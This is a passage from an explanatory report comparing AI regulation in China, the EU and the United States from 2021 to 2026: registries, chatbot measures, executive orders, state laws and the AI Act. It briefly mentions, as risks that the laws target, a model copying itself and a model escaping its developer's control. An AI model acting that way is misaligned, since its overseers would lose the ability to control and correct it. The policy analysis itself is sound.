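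The order of the top two goals is less certain. Sheehan traces both regulations to official worries about online content, and the evidence is strong for news feeds. But he also writes in his 2024 paper that deepfakes first arose as a threat to people's privacy and likenesses, which belongs under the second goal. The Party may have had different reasons for each regulation, which a single ranking would hide.

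When Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced plans for AI legislation in 2023, he warned against letting a geopolitical adversary "write the rules of the road". If Sheehan's ranking is right, that was the least important goal for the people drafting China's rules.

### Does any of this bind anyone?

The objection that the Party can ignore its own rules is a sound argument against the idea that they protect citizens from the state. Sheehan himself accepts that the rules give Chinese people meaningful protection from companies but no comparable protection from the party-state. New York's directory lists algorithms that public agencies use, so that citizens can watch their government. The Chinese registry covers services offered to the public, and it gives the government much more information than it gives citizens.

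State bodies do make some filings. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the filing records to April 2025, estimates that state-linked organisations, including state media and university companies, had made about 22 per cent of the filings for generative AI tools. These are mostly chatbots and similar products. A state-owned company that launches a chatbot has to file like anyone else, but neither regulation gives citizens rights against police algorithms.

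Chinese regulators also exercise more power than their published rules describe. Under the recommendation rules, the authorities must accept a complete filing within 30 working days, which amounts to registration rather than licensing. But from 2023, when generative AI got its own rules, they withheld acceptance of chatbots until they were satisfied with the models. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study published under the pseudonym Bit Wise and based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that this stricter process ran alongside the original registry and that the regulations did not spell it out.

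The evidence on whether the rules constrain companies goes against the objection, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Filings are the easiest evidence to count. The first batch for deep synthesis, in June 2023, had 41 entries, and the one in June 2024 had 492, according to the South China Morning Post, which noted that unregistered algorithms risk removal from app stores. Trivium counted 3,234 by April 2025, and the CAC published a nineteenth batch on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. Companies do file, but the lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed called the original registration fairly easy and largely a formality, so the filings are weak evidence that the rules constrain them.

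Changes to products are better evidence. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan's public filing describes software that makes four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. But these are the companies' own accounts, and Sheehan heard that riders still worked under gruelling conditions. The regulator evidently agreed that the problem remained, because in January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden practices for delivery, ride-hailing, shopping and travel platforms. By May it was reporting progress. According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), the list targets discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for late delivery. Articles 20 and 21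 had covered much the same practices since 2022.

Enforcement of the deepfake provisions has been more visible. In September 2025 the CAC published ten model cases, one of which concerned the security assessment for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. In April 2026 the authorities acted against Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut, and two other AI services for failing to label generated content properly, as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reported. All three belong to ByteDance, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, and had broken newer labelling rules that build on the 2022 ones.

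The largest figures come from a national campaign against AI misuse. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and material that harms minors. Policing false information gives the state wide discretion over speech, while action against impersonation protects people whose face or voice someone has stolen. The totals come from the regulator through state media and cannot show how many deletions served users rather than censorship, but they do show that companies run some risk if they ignore the rules.

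The later regulations added fairly specific requirements, even though the CAC could already shut Toutiao, a news app, out of the app stores in 2018 without any regulation on algorithms. Before the regulations, companies knew that the Party was displeased but had to guess how to satisfy it. Toutiao tried a new default channel in December 2017, and the CAC still blocked its downloads the following April. After 2022, companies had to build an off switch, attach labels and fill in forms, all of which an outsider could have predicted from the regulations. The texts are a good guide to the minimum that Chinese companies must do, but not to how much more officials may demand.

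### Brussels, Washington and New York in the same two years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months before the CAC's first draft. The proposal sorted AI by risk and banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems, those used where errors can seriously harm people, such as hiring, credit and policing, would need risk management, documentation and human oversight. Chatbot providers would have to make clear that users were talking to a machine, and people who published deepfakes would have to disclose that the content was fake. Companies could be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The proposal also included a public database of high-risk systems, similar to the Chinese registry, which would also list many systems used by public authorities.

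None of this was binding by the end of 2022, because the Parliament and the Council were still working on the text. The EU finished a different law, the Digital Services Act, in October 2022. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feeds that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Sheehan and Du call this law the most direct parallel to China's recommendation rules. The EU requirement took effect in August 2023, almost a year and a half after China's requirement for an off switch.

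The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. It sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems. The blueprint created no legal rights, so no one could sue to enforce it.

New York City went further with a local law that its council passed in November 2021. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before use, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. It is narrower than China's article on platform workers but much more exact, because an auditor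 can measure whether software rejects women more often than men, and there is no such test for whether a delivery algorithm has been "improved" enough.

The federal government's most forceful act on AI in these years came three days after the *Blueprint*. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, which are used to train large AI models, and of the equipment to make them. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip above set thresholds for computing power and for the speed of its links to other chips, and the department would normally refuse. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the day, and many chips made abroad with American technology. Suppliers also needed a licence to sell American tools to Chinese factories producing the most advanced chips, and American citizens and residents needed permission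 to help those factories.

The department's stated reason was that China could use the chips for advanced weapons and for surveillance that abuses human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason when he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Bradford's version of the market story, unlike the plain version, allows for this through its exception for national security. The race story fits more closely, because the government heavily burdened American companies' sales abroad but did not limit the AI they could build at home.

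In August, when officials first told Nvidia to seek licences, the company had warned investors that about $400 million of sales in a single quarter were at risk. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links just slow enough to fall below the threshold. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization on 12 December.

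## 2023 and 2024: three governments respond to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and all three governments responded within just over a year. Chinese regulators published a strict draft regulation in April 2023 and a much milder final version in July. In October, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. In December, EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act with a new chapter on the models behind chatbots. France and Germany had tried to weaken that chapter.

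### China's April draft and July text

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, while Chinese companies were rushing to offer products like ChatGPT, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023). Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month earlier. The CAC had written its deep synthesis rules with deepfakes in mind, and it now wanted rules on training data and on what chatbots tell people.

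The public had until 10 May to comment. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May. The CAC and six other agencies published it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft, in DigiChina's translation, with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

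| | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
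| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
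| Penalties where no other law sets any | Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service, no fine |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values", with a list of banned content | Kept, and extended to users |

The accuracy clauses changed the most. A language model writes by predicting likely text, so it sometimes states falsehoods. Developers could not promise that everything it wrote would be true, or vouch for text copied from millions of websites. The final measures require providers to try to ensure accuracy, but not to guarantee it.

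The narrower scope also helped developers. Under the draft, a laboratory might have had to comply while it was still experimenting. The final text exempts companies, universities and research institutes that build or use a model without offering it to the public. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a police force that uses a model internally.

Dropping the fine made less difference than it might seem, because the fine was small and applied only where no other law set a penalty. The final text still refers officials to statutes such as the Personal Information Protection Law, whose fines can be far larger.

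Officials gave up very little control over speech. Providers gained a duty to report illegal content, and the state can block foreign chatbots that break Chinese rules. The final version dropped the draft's clause on verifying users' identities, but the deep synthesis rules already required verification. Users lost the draft's ban on profiling, and adults lost its specific protection against overreliance. Under the narrow definitions set out earlier, the state kept most of its control while some protections weakened. Bradford's account of China allows for that combination, though the CAC published the measures two months before her book came out.

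### Who argued for the softer text

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes attached to the industry ministry. Sun and Zeng say only that the revisions "appear attributable" to such feedback. Their caution is reasonable because nobody outside the CAC saw how it weighed the comments, but some influence is likely because the clauses that changed are the ones critics had called unworkable.

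Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, was one of the leading scholars. The title of her analysis of the final measures used a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A critic could use that argument to ask for looser rules without questioning the Party's concern for security.

The government also had economic reasons to listen. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the property market was in crisis, and officials feared that the American chip controls would cripple Chinese AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final measures directly after the CAC, a position that indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. It had not signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

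The Carnegie Endowment fits this into a cycle in which Beijing tightens control of technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The cycle explains the timing better than a fixed national value could, because the Party wanted control just as much in April as in July. It is less convincing as a general law, because it is based on four periods in eight years, and the same analysts defined the periods and judged how confident Beijing felt in each.

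Their second explanation is specific to chatbots. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches far fewer people than a viral post. On this view, the Party could relax a little because a chatbot's mistakes threatened it less than social media did.

### What a chatbot had to pass

The final measures do not require a general license, only the security assessment and a filing in the existing registry. But regulators did not accept a filing until the model satisfied them, and at first companies had to learn through informal exchanges what regulators wanted.

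In October 2023, a standards committee associated with the CAC published a draft with numerical thresholds. According to Sheehan's summary, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset. When testers asked about sensitive subjects, including ideology, politics, race and gender, more than 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could decline such questions, so a company could not pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss anything difficult.

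*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that these tests consist of thousands of questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. Some companies waited several months for a decision. Others, after seeing the requirements, moved into industrial uses of AI, where the measures did not apply. The July text was milder than the April draft, but the process that developed around it was strict. A requirement that answers be true had given way to a measurable requirement that answers on sensitive subjects be acceptable to the state.

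Eleven companies had permission to offer their chatbots in China by 4 September 2023. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment takes the increase as a sign of growing confidence that companies could control their models.

In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office announced penalties for three companies that had relaunched AI services without approval or adequate safeguards. According to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025), this was the first such case that any Chinese regulator had made public. The violations inspectors found during their campaign included cloning a user's voice without consent, generating instructions for exposing someone's private details, and producing pornography.

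### The AI law that Beijing put off

While the CAC was revising its draft, the State Council published its legislative plan for 2023 on 31 May. The plan listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills the council was preparing for the legislature, as Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) noted. In July, Sheehan expected the targeted regulations to lead up to a national law that might matter as much as the EU's.

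The 2024 plan listed the law again, but the 2025 plan left it out and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang wrote in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that this did not make a law less urgent. Chinese planners often drop bills and revive them later, sometimes under another title, and she thought the new wording left room for several laws on data, algorithms and particular industries.

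Her examples of revived bills are real, but the wording also suits a government that does not want to commit itself. Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the push for growth after ChatGPT. Though Geopolitechs agrees with Zhang that Beijing had not given up on regulation, it would be "genuinely surprised" to see a comprehensive law like the EU's. Some Chinese legislators did want one. Quan Heng, a deputy from Shanghai, proposed in 2025 to sort AI into the AI Act's four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems.

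In Washington, some companies cited the lack of a Chinese AI law as a reason not to regulate strictly in the United States, although Chinese chatbot companies already had to follow regulatory measures.

### Biden's executive order

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made non-binding promises to the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. On 30 October, two days before the British government opened an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, over a hundred pages long, instructed agencies on discrimination, privacy, jobs, immigration and government purchasing, and one section placed legal requirements on private developers.

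Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people to make biological weapons. A company had to report:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
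- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run it, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about them

The tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Until the department set a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report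 the clusters' locations and computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the statutory power to bind companies. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, mainly so that the government could make factories fill military orders first. The act also lets the president collect information from industry to judge what the country can produce for its defence. Republican critics objected that Biden was using a wartime production law to regulate a commercial technology. Defenders replied that the order only collected information, which the statute allows.

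Section 4.2 of the order gave officials no power to stop a developer from releasing a model after reporting alarming test results. Because the company kept that decision, the order counts as evidence for the market story under the definition used here. Its grounds in national defence fit Bradford's version of that story particularly well. At the time, Bradford saw the order as a step towards European-style regulation, a reading that fits the parts on discrimination and privacy better than the part that bound developers.

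The order also led the government to limit its own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they could not meet minimum standards by December. Those rules did not apply to national security systems. A separate framework issued that October covered military and intelligence uses, and prohibited removing human control from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

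These measures depended on who was president. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Colorado's law and its retreat

Congress passed no general AI law in 2023 or 2024, but the states went further. In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state AI law. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. The law required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Organisations using the systems also had to run a risk-management programme, assess the likely effects, notify the people affected, and let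 them correct errors and appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

Colorado's law clearly resembles the EU's approach, down to the phrase "high-risk". One would not have predicted such a law from a national preference for markets, but that preference did show in what followed. Governor Polis signed the law with reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to simplify it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

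Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reported. The state's attorney general had asked for the pause jointly with xAI.

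On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so Colorado's first law never bound anyone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must still disclose when they use automated tools in important decisions, and must explain a refusal within 30 days. People can have wrong data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have the decision reviewed by a human with the authority to change it. The replacement still goes further than any federal statute on such decisions.

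### California's SB 1047

The other important state bill, California's SB 1047, concerned catastrophic risks. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operations threshold came from Biden's order, but the bill's duties went much further.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. From 2026 the developer would have needed a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could have sued, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal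 protection.

Supporters included Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that the bill mostly held companies to promises they had already made. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Other critics worried about developers who publish their models' weights, since those developers cannot control or shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered. Partly in response, Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

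Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied to models according to their size and cost. He wrote that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, that the public might feel falsely secure, and that a large model doing harmless work would face the strictest rules. The two sides disagreed about whether computing power is a good enough proxy for danger. The bill's supporters claimed only that new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first, not that small models were safe.

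Taken at face value, Newsom's reasoning supports a broader law. But he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and those companies had lobbied hard against the bill. The episode supports the market story only weakly, because both houses of California's legislature had voted to limit what companies could release. Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills the same month, including one that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

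### Europe rewrites its draft

Italy's government was the first to act against ChatGPT itself. On 31 March 2023, eleven days before the CAC's draft, its data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the GDPR. The regulator found that OpenAI had given users too little information, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much personal data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to opt out of training and an age check. This fits the rights story, since a European state forced a leading commercial model off the market to protect individual rights.

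ChatGPT was harder to fit into the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal assigned duties according to what a system was for, and a chatbot that can write poems, code or job references has no single purpose. The final act keeps the original structure, with four tiers:

- Banned practices include social scoring, AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, building face databases by scraping the internet, and reading emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.
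- High-risk systems include those used in exams, welfare and border control as well as hiring, credit and policing, and safety parts in products such as medical devices. Their makers' duties are largely those in the proposal, but public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many of them.
- Systems with transparency duties include chatbots and deepfakes, under much the same disclosure rules as in the proposal.
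- Everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, carries minimal risk and has no specific duties.

Fines for banned practices reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models whatever their use. Providers must document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of this. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that is a tenth of the American one and low enough to include GPT-4.

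### France, Germany and the late chapter

The EU nearly had no such chapter. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for binding duties on what it called foundation models. In November, as negotiations neared their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing those duties. They wanted to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. That month, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting when national governments backed away from stricter rules for the largest models.

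France and Germany each had an AI company to protect: Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral was a few months old and already one of Europe's best hopes of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising it. Both companies argued that heavy regulatory duties would favour American rivals with bigger legal departments.

The opposing argument also appealed to small companies. If the maker of a model has no duties, a start-up that builds a hiring tool on top of it is responsible for flaws it can't see or fix. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about three days of talks. The deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with the strictest for the largest. Providers could use a code of practice to show that they comply.

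President Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France still voted for the text with the other governments in February 2024. The same month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament asked whether Mistral had been arguing Microsoft's case to them the previous autumn.

The Parliament adopted the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans applied from February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

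The lobbying weakens the idea that Europe puts rights first regardless of competition. Two of the EU's largest governments put industry first as soon as they had promising companies of their own. Most of the rules survived because the elected Parliament had an equal say, so institutions explain this outcome at least as well as values do.

### What the act leaves out

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. The formal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. France pressed hard for a broad exemption. Civil liberties groups feared that governments would label ordinary surveillance as national security to qualify for it.

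The police got only a partial exemption. Parliament had wanted to ban live face recognition in public places outright, but the final text lets police use it to look for victims of crimes such as trafficking, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. They must register their other high-risk systems, but in a non-public part of the EU database.

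The EU's AI Act binds welfare offices, schools and, with exceptions, the police, but not armies or intelligence services. The Biden administration made roughly the same distinction. China's measures leave out far more, because they cover only services offered to the public.

| | China's interim measures | Biden's order, section 4.2 | EU chapter on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | July 2023 | October 2023 | Agreed December 2023, law in 2024 |
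| Duties began | August 2023 | Early 2024 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Those offered to the public | Above 10²⁶ operations | All, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ |
| Main duty | Control content and pass a security assessment | Report plans and test results | Document the model, and test the largest for dangers |
| Official consent before release? | Yes, in practice, for most chatbots | No | No |

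### Who observers thought was ahead

Most Western commentators in 2023 thought Europe was ahead in regulating AI. Pablo Chavez, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, collected headlines saying so, including the title of Bradford's essay in Foreign Affairs. But he argued that the United States was in many ways moving faster than the EU, and counted at least one major American AI law in every fiscal year since 2019. However, the laws he reviewed mostly dealt with training officials, funding research and the government's own use of AI. They influenced companies through standards and government purchasing, and did not amount to binding rules for the private sector.

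American politicians sometimes said China was ahead when it helped their case. In April 2023, two days after the CAC's draft appeared, Schumer called Beijing's efforts a "wake up call to the nation." He was using the draft to push for American action, before Chinese companies and scholars got it softened.

China's measures on generative AI had been in force for almost four months when EU negotiators finished the AI Act in December 2023. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, announced that the EU was the first continent to set clear rules for AI. The act was, however, the first comprehensive AI law, because it covered far more uses than any Chinese regulation.

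In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang wrote in 2024 that the Chinese rules had received "comparatively little notice" beside the AI Act, and quoted Sheehan's claim that China had been first.

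## 2025: Washington deregulates, the states and Beijing add rules, Brussels proposes delay

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the federal duty to report on the training and testing of the largest models. The same day a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best model at mathematics and coding. American technology shares fell sharply a week later, and politicians in Washington and Brussels began to say the contest with China was closer than they had thought. If sharper competition makes governments loosen their rules, the effect should be visible in 2025.

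### Dominance as federal policy

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He credited America's position partly to "the strength of our free markets" and made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They had 180 days to write an action plan.

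The budget office also had to revise Biden's limits on the government's own use of AI, but it changed them less than the order's language suggested. Its April 2025 memo still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, keep people in charge of them, and give those affected a way to appeal, limits that the market story predicts.

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Factba.se, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and complained that the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation" and that the GDPR imposed endless compliance costs on small firms. He later accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance and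 propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in its introduction and compares it to the space race. The plan's recommendations do not bind companies by themselves. Many are deregulatory, such as the recommendations that agencies repeal rules that slow AI down and reconsider past enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

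Other recommendations would increase the government's role. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) recommends that the Commerce Department work with developers to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. It also recommends that research institutions receiving federal money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that this be enforced instead of left to voluntary promises. The plan calls for more research into controlling AI systems, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer.

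One of the plan's recommendations fits the market story badly: the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* called the plan's provision on model content "remarkably heavy-handed" for a deregulatory document. The rule applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell the public models that express any opinion. But officials now had a say in what a product may express, which is the kind of power the control story attributes to China.

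Trump's chip policy also fits the race story poorly. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is far more powerful than any chip Nvidia had recently been allowed to sell in China. A government that believed it was racing for decisive superiority would have little reason to let its rival buy the equipment. Supporters argued that the sale would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but to do so they had to abandon the simpler argument that whatever helps China's AI hurts America.

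### Congress protects the states

Congress did pass a binding law on AI that year. The Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and Trump signed on 19 May, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

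Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material rather than check each complaint within two days, and that people could use false complaints to silence critics. Trump gave them some cause for concern in March, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself and claimed that nobody was treated worse online. The act still counts as protection under the definitions used here because its main effect is to shield the people in the pictures. China's Civil Code had given people a right against forged likenesses more than four years earlier, though they have to sue to enforce it.

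The larger fight was over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Special Senate procedures let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal broadband funds, so states that kept their AI laws would risk losing the money.

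Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the ban, and that it was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both campaigned against it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

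Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Daily Caller News Foundation identified the one vote against removal as Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced he would not seek re-election.

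The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters had no reason to defend the provision once it was sure to fail. Even Cruz voted to remove it. But the result shows there was no majority for stopping the states from regulating AI, at least without a national law to replace theirs. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December.

### What the states enacted

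By 21 November the states had enacted 136 AI-related laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Most did not regulate companies. Of the 136, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mainly by punishing the people who make or spread them, and 19 applied only to public bodies. MultiState counted 26 that placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. Nebraska and Maryland barred the use of an algorithm as the only basis for refusing to cover medical care. California required companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break.

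Support for these laws didn't follow party lines. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, found that Republican-leaning states had signed more AI bills into law than Democratic-leaning ones. But no other state passed a broad law like Colorado's, and the Republican governor of Virginia vetoed the bill that came closest.

Texas legislators began with an ambitious proposal, but the version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June bans only certain intentional acts, such as developing or using AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), unequal results are not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

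The Texas act is stricter with state agencies. They may not use AI for social scoring, which the EU's AI Act also prohibits, and they must tell people when they are dealing with AI. When Abbott signed the act, he noted that the ban on state AI laws then before Congress might override it, and said that if it did, his agencies should do whatever was needed to protect the state's federal funding.

### California's SB 53

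After Governor Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

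The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and counts any later training towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains four main duties:

- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish, follow and review every year a document explaining how it decides whether a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses outside testers. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.
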